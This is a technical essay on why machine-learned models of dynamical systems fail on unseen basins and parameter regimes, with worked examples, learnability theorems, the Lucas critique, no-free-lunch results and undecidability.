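Changing a coefficient of the Lorenz equations from 28 to 28.001 will therefore generally produce an inequivalent attractor, which is strictly a topological shift, although recordings from the two systems would look practically the same. By the same standard, a learned model of the Lorenz system with a small error in one coefficient would generally fail as a reconstruction, however well it matched the long-run statistics. For chaotic systems of this type, strict equivalence needs some tolerance to be a useful criterion.

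### Translation into covariate and concept shift

The older terms for distribution shift describe these cases more precisely. For a model that predicts one step at a time, a move to any unseen basin is a covariate shift without overlap, no matter how different the two attractors are. The Duffing system is one example.

This remains true if the model predicts the final attractor directly. In a deterministic system, the attractor is a function of the starting state, and the function doesn't change when the starting state moves to another basin. Göring and colleagues write that trajectories in each basin follow a different statistical law. These laws are different values of one function, and the training data cover only some of them.

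The translation assumes that the input fully determines the state. Suppose an electrode records only a neuron's voltage. The same reading can occur in a cell that is settling to rest and in one that is about to fire, so what follows depends on the basin. If the current voltage is the only input, a change of basin is a concept shift. The change is a covariate shift again if the input also contains enough past readings to tell the two cells apart.

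A bifurcation, like a change in the friction coefficient, is a concept shift if the control parameter is hidden and a covariate shift if it is one of the model's inputs. In the Duffing system, a ball at rest at x = 1 has an acceleration of −b − 0.1, which is −1.1 when b = 1 and +0.9 when b = −1. With b as an input, the same rule holds on both sides of the bifurcation, but the training and test inputs again do not overlap if all the training data came from positive b. When b is hidden but changes slowly, a model that takes recent motion as input may be able to infer b and treat it as if it were observed.

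Rate-induced tipping fits the same scheme. In the example above, a model that observes both x and λ needs only one rule for dx/dt, however fast λ changes. When λ changes faster, the system reaches combinations of x and λ that never occurred while x was keeping up with its equilibrium.

The table below compares several of the cases. The middle column concerns states only and ignores parameters.

| Change | Topologically different? | Could training data cover the new states? | Change in the one-step rule |
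|---|---|---|---|
| Training cycle of radius 1 grows to radius 2 | No | Not with data from the cycle alone | Large |
| Hopf parameter μ rises from −0.0001 to 0.0001 | Yes | Yes | At most 0.0002 within radius 1 |
| Right-hand to left-hand Duffing basin | No | No | None |
| Resting to spiking basin of the neuron | Yes | No | None |
| Duffing parameter b falls from 1 to −1 | Yes | Yes, with widely spread starting states | Large |
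| Lorenz coefficient rises from 28 to 28.001 | Generally yes | Almost entirely | Very small |

The topological column does not reliably predict the other two. The left-hand Duffing basin involves no new topology, but a flexible learner has no data from it. A model that ignores the new Hopf cycle makes only a tiny error, even though the topology is new. In the difficult cases, the learner lacks information about the vector field, either in a region of state space or at parameter values that the data don't cover.

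## Why a new regime is harder to predict than a new distribution

According to Durstewitz and colleagues, a new regime is harder to predict than a new distribution because the form of the motion changes. A fuller argument needs three premises, none of which holds for every change of regime. First, trajectories from the old regime never enter the new region, so the old and new data do not overlap at all. Second, a prediction succeeds only if it gets the long-run behaviour right, which is a stricter test than a small average error. Third, small errors in the learned law can drastically change the long-run behaviour.

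### Why the data never reach the new region

A hospital that sees few older patients will still see some if it waits long enough. Observing a trajectory for longer doesn't help with an unseen basin, because no trajectory leaves its own basin. Göring and colleagues checked this on the Duffing system by training their recurrent network on increasing amounts of data. The errors over both basins stayed high when all the data came from one basin, but soon fell when the data came from both.

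Longer recordings are of limited use even inside the observed basin. The area of a small patch of starting states changes at the relative rate ∂(dx/dt)/∂x + ∂(dy/dt)/∂y, which is a = −1/2 everywhere for the Duffing system, so after time t the area has been multiplied by e^(−t/2). Göring and colleagues simulated trajectories of 40 time units, by the end of which a patch has about two billionths of its original area. Late data mostly repeat earlier information about the dynamics near the equilibrium, so new starting states add far more information than longer recordings.

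Training and test data can still overlap in some cases. Strong noise can carry a system back and forth across a basin boundary, and an experimenter can sometimes push it across. A bifurcation may also leave a smaller gap than an unseen basin. If the training values of the control parameter end just short of the critical value, the learner only has to extrapolate a short way along one variable.

### Judging a model by its long-run behaviour

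On a chaotic system, a perfect model can have a larger squared error than a useless one that always predicts the mean. The Lorenz system at its standard settings has a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.9, so an error of one millionth in the starting state grows to about 1 in ln(10⁶)/0.9 ≈ 15 time units. Some time later, the forecast and the recording are like two independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance σ², their expected squared difference is 2σ², twice the expected squared error of predicting the mean.

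Göring and colleagues therefore compare where trajectories spend their time. They start the true system and the model from the same state, let both run, and record the share of time that each spends in every region of state space. This gives two distributions, μ for the system and μ′ for the model. To measure the distance between them, they project both onto a line. In one dimension, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance that points have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and sorting the points is enough to compute it. Averaging over 1,000 lines in random directions gives the sliced Wasserstein distance SW₁. The statistical error is its average over a grid of K starting states:

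E_stat = (1/K)·Σ SW₁(μ_k, μ′_k).

For the topological error, a starting state counts as correct only if it meets three conditions:

- All Lyapunov exponents have the same signs in the model as in the true system.
- The largest exponent is within 25% of the true one.
- The two limit sets, meaning the sets that the trajectories finally settle on, are close together. The measure is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. For the Duffing system it has to be below 0.4.

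These conditions don't suit every system. The relative tolerance on the largest exponent divides the error by the exponent's true value, which is zero for a limit cycle.

Suppose a model of the Duffing system has only the right-hand valley and sends every ball there. A ball that starts in the left-hand basin actually settles at (−√10, 0), but the model puts it at (√10, 0), which is 2√10 ≈ 6.32 away. Projecting onto a random line multiplies this distance by 2/π on average, giving 4.03. In any region that is symmetric about the origin, half of the starting states are in the left-hand basin. Ignoring the time before the ball settles, the statistical error is therefore about 2.0 and the topological error is 50%.

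Theorem 3.3 of Göring and colleagues generalises this example. If a model fails to reproduce an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. From any starting state in the missed basin, the model's trajectory enters the neighbourhood of some other attractor, where the true trajectory never goes, so SW₁ between the two distributions is positive. Integrating SW₁ over the basin gives the basin's volume times an intermediate value of SW₁, which depends mainly on how far apart the two attractors are. The topological error counts every starting state in the basin as wrong. A similar proof covers models that have an attractor the true system lacks.

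The result depends on the tolerances. When the Duffing parameter b is −0.001, the two valley floors are only 0.2 apart, so a model with a single valley passes all three tests from every starting state if the distance limit is still 0.4. Basin volume is also a poor measure of an attractor's importance. An attractor whose basin fills 1% of the state space adds only 1% to the topological error, even if it corresponds to an epileptic seizure.

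A model can also get long-run behaviour wrong when there is no new regime. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained neural differential equations on 10,000 points from the Lorenz attractor. The simplest network's vector field had an average error below 5% at 8,000 test points on the same attractor, yet its trajectories spent their time in the wrong parts of state space. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was about right, but the strongly negative one, which describes how fast trajectories contract onto the attractor, was far off.

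The likely reason is that a small error in a function allows a large error in its slope. Adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1, and Lyapunov exponents depend on slopes. When Park and colleagues also trained the networks to match the derivatives of the true system, the long-run errors fell sharply:

| Network | Distance between distributions, without derivatives | With derivatives | Error in Lyapunov exponents, without derivatives | With derivatives |
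|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 18.97 | 0.68 | 9.70 | 0.01 |
| Residual | 1.36 | 0.14 | 10.85 | 0.01 |
| Fourier | 10.54 | 1.31 | 22.16 | 0.05 |

They also proved a guarantee for an idealised class of chaotic systems. If the model and its derivatives are accurate at every step, some true trajectory stays close to the model's trajectory. That true trajectory may be atypical, with long-run statistics that almost no other trajectory shares, so the guarantee also requires assuming that it is typical. On one test system that violates this assumption, matching the derivatives didn't correct the model's long-run statistics.

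The long-run standard is therefore demanding in familiar regimes too, so it can't by itself explain why new ones are harder to predict. It is also lenient in some ways, because a model that gets the Duffing ball's swings wrong will still do well if it gets the valley floor right.

### How a small error can decide the outcome

In the following equation, a tiny error in the law can decide which state the system ends in:

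dx/dt = x − x³ + p.

The equilibria are the solutions of x³ − x = p. When p is between about −0.385 and 0.385, there are three, and the outer two are stable. As p rises, the lower stable equilibrium and the unstable middle one approach each other. They meet in a fold bifurcation where the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is zero, at x = −1/√3 ≈ −0.58 and p = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385. Beyond this value of p, neither exists, and a system that was resting in the lower state moves to the upper one, at x ≈ 1.15.

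Suppose a learner has data for p between −0.2 and 0.2 and recovers the equation correctly except that it multiplies p by 1.026. Within the training range, its error in dx/dt is at most about 0.005. At p = 0.38 the error is 0.01, and the model behaves as the true system would at p = 0.39. The true system still has a stable state at −0.63 and stays there. The model has no such state, so its forecast rises slowly and then jumps to 1.16. The forecast is off by only 0.06 after 10 time units but by 1.79 after 30. At p = 0, the same error of 0.01 in p would move the lower state by just 0.005.

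Trede and colleagues describe a more general way for errors to grow outside the training range. In most physical equations, a control parameter affects only a few terms, but a flexible network lets it affect all of them. Training data from a limited range leave many of these extra dependences undetermined, and their effect can grow in proportion to the parameter. Suppose disturbances near an equilibrium have a growth rate of −1 for every value of the parameter p, but the model has learned a rate of −1 + 0.05p. The error is at most 0.05 for p between 0 and 1, but at p = 20 the model's rate reaches zero and it predicts a bifurcation that doesn't exist.

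Small errors matter most near a critical value or far outside the training range. Elsewhere they usually just shift a stable equilibrium slightly, and even mistiming a bifurcation does little harm if the new attractor is close to the old one. Sensitivity can also help the learner estimate p much more precisely from a recording made close to the fold, because at p = 0.38 the lower equilibrium moves about ten times as far for a given change in p as it does at p = 0.

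Disturbances in the recording also die out more and more slowly, a sign that the lower state is about to vanish, but this doesn't reveal where the system will go next. A learner trained only on states near −0.6 has no data on the vector field around 1.15, so it can infer the upper state only if there is good reason to assume a cubic equation.

### Policy changes and structural breaks

Economists ran into a related problem half a century ago. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the practice of comparing policies by simulating them in large statistical models of the economy. Such a model has the form

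y_(t+1) = F(y_t, x_t, θ, e_t),

where y is the state of the economy, x contains outside influences including policy, θ is a list of estimated parameters, and e is random noise. Simulating a new policy means changing the future values of x while keeping F and θ fixed. But F and θ summarise people's decisions, which depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes their expectations.

Consumer spending is one of Lucas's examples. Suppose people spend a share k of their permanent income, a discounted average of the income they expect. When incomes fluctuate unpredictably, people estimate future income from past income, giving less weight to earlier years. An unexplained rise of 1 in income then raises spending in the first year by k(1 − βλ), where β is their discount factor and λ is the factor by which the weights fall each year. With k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, that is 0.22. If the government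 instead announces a permanent rise of 1 and people believe it, they spend 0.9 more at once, but an equation fitted to the old data would still predict a first-year increase of 0.22.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting them for recent errors, which works well if the parameter vector θ drifts slowly. But if θ drifts as a random walk, short-term forecasts can be accurate even though the long-run variance is infinite. He concluded that simulations with these models "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the actual consequences of alternative policies.

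Lucas made an early version of the argument that short-term accuracy doesn't guarantee long-run accuracy, but his version does not depend on topology. Perfect knowledge of the old equations would be enough to predict behaviour in an unseen basin, where the old law still applies, but not in Lucas's case, where the law itself changes.

Durstewitz and colleagues cite *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) for the view that abrupt changes can't be predicted from historical patterns alone. A structural break is a sudden change in the parameters of a time series. Pesaran and colleagues are more optimistic than the citation suggests, because they learn from the breaks themselves. Their method assumes that the parameters of every regime, past or future, come from one common distribution, and estimates both this distribution and the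 chance that the current regime will end. For example, a regime with a 98% chance of surviving each month has a 22% chance of ending within a year. The forecast averages over the possible breaks and the parameters that might follow them.

In the 2004 working-paper version, this method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignored future breaks, especially over long horizons. According to the paper, past regimes are informative about the next one if their parameters were similar, and much less so if they varied widely. In effect, the method restores a kind of overlap by treating each regime as one data point. It has little relevant data if the record contains only one regime, or if the next regime is unlike all the earlier ones.

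### How much of the difficulty comes from topology

The main objection to the claim that a new regime is harder to predict is that it compares a new regime without overlap to a distribution shift with overlap. Without overlap, prediction under a distribution shift is also impossible in general. The example of odd- and even-numbered points on a line showed this without involving topology.

The available experiments mostly support this objection. The Duffing system's two basins have the same topology, yet flexible models trained on one fail on the other. When Göring and colleagues trained the same three types of model on both basins, the statistical errors were between 0.0014 and 0.0027. The neuron's resting and spiking basins do differ in topology, but a recurrent network that Durstewitz and colleagues trained on both basins reproduced the noise-driven switch from rest to spiking. In these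 cases, the models' success depended on having training data from both basins.

Flexible models make the bound of Ben-David and colleagues trivial when the basins are separate. Göring and colleagues argue instead that bounds based on the distance between two distributions are meaningless here because the data need not contain noise. The lack of noise doesn't seem to be the real obstacle, since choosing starting states at random is enough to define such a distance.

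*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), a benchmark for large networks trained on simulations of physical systems, allows a rough comparison of different shifts. The median ratio of a model's error under a shift to its error in conditions it saw during training was 1.3 for unfamiliar initial conditions, 1.9 for unfamiliar dynamics and 1.6 for both together. Changes in the dynamics were thus harder on the whole, though for some equations a shift reduced the error. The benchmark varied the scale of the dynamics, which need not change their topology, so the result doesn't show that a change in topology caused the larger errors.

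Topological change seems to be the usual reason that training data don't cover a new regime. A second attractor has its own basin, and after a bifurcation the system often settles somewhere it has never been. A topological shift therefore seems to be a good warning sign that data will be missing, even if the missing data cause the prediction errors. This is a weaker claim than saying that the topological change itself makes the regime harder to predict.

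Topology does make one direct difference, which involves symmetry. The Duffing system is mirror-symmetric, so its vector field satisfies f(−x, −y) = −f(x, y). A learner given this symmetry can replace any fitted vector field g(x, y) with ½·(g(x, y) − g(−x, −y)), which always satisfies it. Data from the right-hand basin then also cover the left-hand one, which makes the unseen regime easy to predict. The symmetry must be built in beforehand, because data from one basin are equally compatible with a left-hand valley of a different shape.

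This shortcut can't produce a topologically new regime, such as spiking from rest, because a symmetry of this kind is a conjugacy, which preserves the topology of the dynamics. To predict such a regime, the learner needs some other knowledge about the equations.

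## The theorem that unseen regimes cannot be learned in general

Durstewitz and colleagues write that "in its most general form, the topological OOD [out-of-domain] problem is intractable". By "general" they seem to mean without any restriction on the system, because they then list promising approaches, such as building in known physics or training on related systems. For the intractability claim they cite Göring and colleagues, who prove in Theorem 4.2 that the problem is not strictly learnable. The proof relies on the fact that one can change a vector field in one region without changing it anywhere else.

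### Strict learnability

In ordinary learning theory, a class of models is learnable if the learned model's error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, whatever distribution the data come from. Göring and colleagues use a different definition for unseen basins. Let H be the class of allowed models, and let H₀ contain those with zero error on the training basins. The problem is strictly learnable if every model in H₀ also has zero error on the test basins. They assume that H contains at least one model with zero error on both, so failure can't be due to H being too small.

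This definition does not refer to a learning algorithm. If the problem is strictly learnable, any algorithm that reaches a perfect fit succeeds. If it isn't, an algorithm may still succeed by happening to pick a good model from H₀.

A single bad model is enough to violate strict learnability, so Göring and colleagues also define a graded version for models with adjustable parameters. Let Θ₀ be the set of parameter settings that give zero error on the training basins. The learnability distribution is

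p(ε | D) = (volume of the settings in Θ₀ with test error ε) / (volume of Θ₀),

where D is the training data. The more of this distribution lies at zero, the easier the problem.

The result depends partly on how the programmer writes the model. Suppose the data leave one parameter θ free between 0 and 1, and the model misses the second basin whenever θ is above 0.9. Then 10% of the perfectly fitting settings fail. If the programmer instead writes θ = φ² and adjusts φ, the same models miss the basin when φ is above 0.949, so only about 5% of the settings fail.

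### The proof

Theorem 4.2 concerns a multistable system and allows every continuously differentiable vector field as a model. It also assumes that the motion in the test basins is not topologically transitive, meaning that trajectories from some open region never reach some other open region. Any basin where friction brings everything to rest meets this condition. Under these assumptions, infinitely many vector fields have zero error on the training basins and an error of at least some ε > 0 on the test basins.

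For two basins, the proof starts from the true vector field f and picks a small open patch V in the unseen basin, away from the true attractor. Inside V it picks a smaller closed region K. A bump function Λ equals 1 on K, falls smoothly to 0 at the edge of V and stays 0 outside. Let s be any smooth vector field with a stable equilibrium somewhere in K. The altered field is

g = (1 − Λ)·f + Λ·s.

Outside V, g equals f, so it has no error on the training basin. On K, g equals s, so it has an attractor that the true system lacks. Under g, every starting state that leads to this attractor ends in the wrong place. The false equilibrium can be placed at infinitely many points of K, which gives infinitely many such models, though one would have been enough, according to a footnote to the proof.

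The equation dx/dt = x − x³ makes this concrete. It has stable equilibria at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0, so negative starting states end at −1 and positive ones at 1. Suppose a learner knows dx/dt exactly for every negative x. To plant a false attractor at 0.5, let V run from 0.3 to 0.7 and K from 0.4 to 0.6, and let s(x) = 0.5 − x, which pulls the state toward 0.5. At a fraction t of the way from the edge of K to the edge of V, a standard choice for the bump function is

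Λ = e^(−1/(1−t)) / (e^(−1/t) + e^(−1/(1−t))).

It joins the flat parts at both ends so smoothly that all derivatives match.

| x | True dx/dt | Altered dx/dt |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| 0.45 | 0.359 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.384 | −0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.288 | 0.288 |

The altered system has a stable equilibrium at 0.5 and an unstable one at about 0.64. States that start between 0 and 0.64 therefore end at 0.5 instead of 1, while those that start above 0.64 still end at 1. For starting states spaced evenly between 0 and 2, the topological error is 32%. The statistical error is 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16, ignoring the time before the state settles.

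The false basin is larger than the patch, because trajectories that start outside the patch can run into the trap, and on a line they can't go round it. A patch only 0.002 wide near x = 0.9 could stop every trajectory that starts between 0 and the patch. Göring and colleagues' proof places the false basin inside the patch, but this slip doesn't invalidate the theorem, since a larger false basin only increases the error.

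The argument about odd and even points on a line also applies here, although it is not part of the published theorem. A learner trained on negative x would produce the same model whether f or g were the true law. By the triangle inequality, the model's statistical errors in these two cases add up to at least 0.16, so any learner has an error of at least 0.08 in at least one of them.

### How much the premises matter

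The proof needs a large class of allowed laws, and forbidding abrupt changes in the vector field still leaves the class large enough. For example, a law can follow the true law, x − x³, for x ≤ 0 and switch to x − 2x² for positive x. The two pieces have the same value and slope at 0, and the second sends every positive starting state to 0.5. Between 0 and 1, the slope of the second piece never exceeds 3 in size, compared with 2 for the true law.

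Allowing only analytic functions does rule out the proof's construction. A function is analytic if it equals a power series near every point, as polynomials, sines and exponentials do. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so no other analytic law matches x − x³ for all negative x. Bump functions aren't analytic, because they are zero on whole intervals but not everywhere. With this restriction, knowing the training basin exactly would make the unseen basin strictly learnable.

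But the knowledge would have to be extraordinarily exact. Consider the analytic law

dx/dt = x − x³ − (3/8)·(1 + tanh(20(x − ½))),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. For negative x, the added term is smaller than two billionths. At x = 0.5 it cancels the true law, and beyond that point it outweighs it, so practically every positive starting state ends at 0.5. No real recording could distinguish this law from the true one using negative x alone.

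The example matters for neural networks because they often use tanh units. Göring and colleagues trained neural differential equations made of tanh units on the Duffing system, so the learned vector fields were analytic. Theorem 4.2 doesn't strictly apply to a fixed network like this. Göring and colleagues apply it to flexible models in the limit where the models can approximate any dynamics. The practical conclusion is much the same for a finite network, since adding one tanh unit is enough to produce the false attractor above.

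The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the dynamics in the training basin without noise. This makes the negative result stronger, because measurement error would only leave more models that fit the data. The theorem doesn't apply when random forces push the state itself into the other basin, because the learner then has data from there.

The theorem is stated for multistable systems, but its proof only requires an open region that no training trajectory enters. A system with a single attractor can also have such a region. For example, dx/dt = −x has its only attractor at 0, and trajectories that start between −1 and 1 never leave that interval. A model trained only on these trajectories could have a false attractor at 2 and fit them just as well.

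Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, reach a matching result for single trajectories. They call a system discoverable within a class of functions if no other law in the class fits the observed trajectory. Among all continuous vector fields on a region, a system is discoverable only if its trajectory is dense, meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to every point. If the trajectory left a gap, the law could be changed inside the gap and still fit the data. Even a trajectory on the Lorenz attractor isn't dense in three-dimensional space, because the attractor has no volume.

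The requirements are weaker if the learner considers only analytic fields. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that the Lorenz system is then discoverable from a single trajectory, because its attractor has an estimated dimension of 2.06 and any dimension above 2 is enough. A single trajectory is never enough if the system has an analytic conserved quantity, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. The learner can add any term that vanishes at the observed energy to the law and still fit the data perfectly.

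The Lorenz system is another reason not to put too much weight on strict learnability. Flexible methods reconstruct its attractor well from fairly short recordings, even though infinitely many continuously differentiable laws fit such a recording and behave differently elsewhere. The Duffing system has the same ambiguity, but there the methods fail on the second basin, so the theorem alone can't explain why they succeed in one case and fail in the other. The likely reason is that the Lorenz model has to be accurate mainly near its data, whereas the second Duffing basin is far from any data.

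### An unseen range of a control parameter

The published theorem concerns unseen basins at fixed parameters, but the same reasoning extends to parameter values outside the training range. Consider

dx/dt = px − x³.

Like the Duffing system, this one has a pitchfork bifurcation. The only stable state is 0 when p is negative, and there are two, at ±√p, when p is positive. Suppose the learner knows the law exactly for every x and every p up to −0.1. The following law fits equally well:

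dx/dt = m(p)·x − x³, where m(p) = p for p ≤ −0.1 and m(p) = p − 5(p + 0.1)² for p > −0.1.

The two pieces of m meet at p = −0.1 with the same value and slope, so the law is continuously differentiable in both x and p. The largest value of m is −0.05, at p = 0, so the bifurcation never happens in this model. At p = 1 its only stable state is 0, whereas the true system has stable states at −1 and 1.

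A stronger assumption about p removes this particular ambiguity. Trede and colleagues observe that in many physical systems the control parameter enters linearly, as f₀(x) + p·f₁(x). Their examples are the Lorenz equations, the SIR model of epidemics and almost any chemical reaction system. If the learner knows that the law has this form, knowing the vector field exactly at two values of p is enough to calculate it at all others, because the difference between the two fields determines f₁. The law with m(p) doesn't have this form. However, real recordings provide information about the field only along the observed trajectories, so part of f₁ can remain undetermined even when the learner knows the form of the law.

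### What the theorem leaves open

"Underdetermined" would describe Theorem 4.2 better than "intractable", because the data don't contain the information that separates f from g. In computer science, an intractable problem is one that takes too much time or memory to solve, but even an infinitely fast computer would be no better at choosing between f and g. Separately, some questions about long-run behaviour are hard or impossible to compute even when the equations are fully known.

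The theorem also doesn't establish how common the bad models are. There are infinitely many of them, but for any chosen tolerance, infinitely many other models fit the training basin perfectly and are off by less than that tolerance outside it. One can get these by adding a bump too small to create an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't specify how large ε is either. Göring and colleagues describe the errors as very high, and the construction can make them so, but they prove only that the errors stay above some positive number.

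The learnability distribution would measure how common bad models are, but it requires a model class with finitely many parameters. The class of all continuously differentiable vector fields cannot be described by finitely many parameters and has no natural notion of volume. Any statement about the proportion of bad models therefore depends on the particular network.

Even a known distribution would not determine which model training produces. Göring and colleagues note that training doesn't sample the perfectly fitting models evenly, because the initial parameters and the optimiser make some more likely than others. This bias could help or hurt in the unseen basin, and only experiments can show which. For example, a method strongly biased towards simple polynomial laws would always select x − x³ over its altered version.

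### Hume, grue and no free lunch

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any conclusion that goes beyond past experience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains, he considered two kinds of argument. A demonstrative argument, which uses logic alone, can't support such a conclusion. A probable argument, which is based on experience, would be circular because it would already assume that experience is a guide to what lies beyond it.

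Theorem 4.2 resembles the first half of this argument. A vector field that follows x − x³ for negative x and has an attractor at 0.5 is logically possible and consistent with the data. But the theorem is narrower than Hume's problem. Hume doubted that anyone could justify even expecting the sun to rise tomorrow, whereas Göring and colleagues assume that the law stays constant over time and that the learner knows it perfectly throughout the training basin.

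Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is a closer match. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is observed before a certain time t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue. Every emerald observed before t is both green and grue, so the two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds not observed before t. The altered vector field g is analogous to grue, except that its boundary is in state space instead of time.

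Needing a special patch doesn't make g artificial, because f needs one too if g is the starting point. Goodman made the same point about grue. If "bleen" is defined like "grue" but with the two colours swapped, someone who grew up with those two words would have to mention t to define "green", so "green" would seem artificial to them. Although f is analytic and g is not, this difference depends on the scale used for x. If the scale itself contains a smooth local stretch, f is no longer analytic either.

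According to the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry*, a method that is free to extend any regularity will also extend grue-like ones, and so risks supporting any hypothesis on any evidence. A learner that treats all continuously differentiable vector fields alike runs the same risk.

In machine learning, the best-known results of this kind are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with eight kinds of oatmeal, defined by three yes-or-no features. A learner knows whether six of them taste good and must predict the other two, which can be labelled in four ways. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and none right under the fourth. Averaged over the four, its error is ½, the same as for guessing. Wolpert concluded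 that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average".

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because the average gives every labelling equal weight. Equal weights amount to assuming that seen cases carry no information about unseen ones, which already makes learning impossible. They defend a weaker claim that doesn't need the average, which is that every algorithm that uses only data fails in some situation where another algorithm succeeds.

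Theorem 4.2 is closer to this weaker statement. A learner that always answers f succeeds if f is true and fails if g is true, and a learner that always answers g does the reverse. The theorem involves no averaging, so the objection to equal weights doesn't apply. For the same reason, Theorem 4.2 is not evidence that all methods do equally well in unseen basins.

A later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), gives a formula that shows the role of assumptions. A learner's performance depends on the inner product of two vectors, which measures how well they align. Each vector has one entry for every possible target function. Roughly, a learner does well if it favours the functions that actually occur. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes excluding artificial cases as "the only chance for learning".

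### Underdetermination or a guide to assumptions

A critic could fairly call Theorem 4.2 a restatement of underdetermination in the language of dynamical systems, because its central step is not specific to motion, attractors or topology. Adding the same bump to a model of house prices would change its predictions for a district with no sales. Göring and colleagues describe the problem with very large function libraries as underspecification.

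Göring and colleagues also prove that a learner with the right library of terms can usually recover the whole system from data in one basin, and the theorem is more useful alongside this result. Comparing different classes of laws shows how much the learner has to assume. In the table below, the learner has data on x − x³ for negative x only.

| Laws the learner allows | Do exact data for x < 0 determine the rest? | Effect of small errors |
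|---|---|---|
| All continuously differentiable laws | No | – |
| All analytic laws | Yes | Errors of two billionths can hide a false attractor |
| Laws with f(−x) = −f(x) | Yes | Errors carry over unchanged |
| Polynomials up to the third degree | Yes, from four points | Errors of 0.001 at x = −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2 can grow to 0.11 at x = 1 |

An assumption is therefore useful only if it removes the ambiguity and also keeps small errors from growing large. Analyticity removes the ambiguity but lets small errors grow. The symmetry meets both requirements, and the polynomial form comes fairly close, but data from negative x alone cannot confirm either of these last two assumptions.

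Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider where such assumptions come from, drawing on the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sober argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that Hume was wrong to conclude from this that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". On this view, many learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that contains the user's assumptions, and one can judge each algorithm by how well it does if those assumptions hold.

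Each assumption still needs its own justification, but this can come from outside the recording. For example, a physiologist who has recorded a neuron only at rest may have separately measured its ion channels at voltages the resting cell never reaches. Those measurements could justify a particular form for the equations, and with it a prediction about spiking.

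## Undecidability and computational hardness in dynamical systems

In some dynamical systems, no algorithm can work out where a trajectory ends up, even from perfect equations. These systems are exceptions to the claim by Durstewitz and colleagues that anyone who knew a system's laws precisely could predict its behaviour anywhere in its state and parameter space. The claim is right for the two-variable neuron. If ion-channel measurements gave a physiologist the exact equations of the resting neuron, the physiologist could calculate the spiking regime from them. In other systems, the equations are too hard to find, or no amount of data would answer the learner's question. All these limits are separate from Theorem 4.2, which concerns a region without data.

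### A dynamical system that runs programs

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed how a single particle moving in three dimensions can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step the machine reads one symbol and, depending on that symbol and its current state, may rewrite the symbol, change state and move one cell left or right. It halts when it enters certain states. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every machine and every starting tape, whether the machine ever halts.

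Moore stores the tape in the coordinates of a point in a square. If the tape contains only zeros and ones, the symbols to the right of the machine's position become the binary digits of x, and those to the left become the binary digits of y. To move one cell to the right, the map removes the first digit of x and puts it at the front of y. This stretches the square by a factor of two in the x direction and squeezes it by the same factor in the y direction. Rewriting a symbol moves the point by a fixed amount, and a few extra digits hold the machine's internal state. Each step depends on only a few digits, so the square divides into a finite number of blocks, and the map stretches and moves each block as a whole.

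Halting now means landing in one particular block. No algorithm can decide for every starting point, even when the coordinates are exact fractions, whether it will reach that block and so belongs to the block's basin of attraction. Moore shows that it is also undecidable whether a point is periodic and whether the map is chaotic. He represents the map physically as the motion of a particle in a billiard with finitely many parabolic mirrors, which widen or narrow the spacing between trajectories. Softening the walls gives a smooth potential.

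In ordinary chaos, prediction fails because small errors in the starting state grow. Moore's system is unpredictable even when the starting state is known exactly. A long enough simulation will show that the trajectory reaches the block if it ever does, but no general test can rule out a later arrival when it hasn't reached the block yet.

Later constructions are closer to the systems and models in the reconstruction literature. *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems* (2023) builds a system with seven variables and a stable equilibrium whose basin no algorithm can compute. *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes Siegelmann and Sontag's proof that, for a particular recurrent neural network with fixed integer weights, no algorithm can decide whether a given starting state ever reaches zero. So even if a network reconstructed a system perfectly,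 we could not always determine where the network's trajectories end up.

Long-run statistics can also be uncomputable. *On the algorithmic descriptive complexity of attractors in topological dynamics* (2023) cites a 2020 paper by Rojas and Yampolsky, *How to lose at Monte Carlo*, about the map that replaces x with ax(1 − x). For certain values of a, almost every trajectory divides its time across the interval in the same proportions, but no algorithm can compute those proportions.

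The Duffing system has a feature that Moore's lacks. A ball with negative energy can't cross the hump, so a simulation with a strict bound on its rounding error can stop once the energy is certainly below zero and report which side the ball is on. Friction eventually brings the energy below zero for every starting state except those exactly on the basin boundary.

### What noise restores

David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorems, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that undecidability results in physics set limits that are "inviolable". The limits do hold for exact mathematical systems, but the constructions used to prove them require extreme precision. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) discusses the objection that a tape of n cells needs a precision of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. In a billiard one metre wide, storing 100 cells would require placing the particle to within about 10⁻³⁰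 metres, about a million billion times smaller than a proton. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) notes that squeezing all configurations of a machine into a bounded region always puts some very different ones arbitrarily close together.

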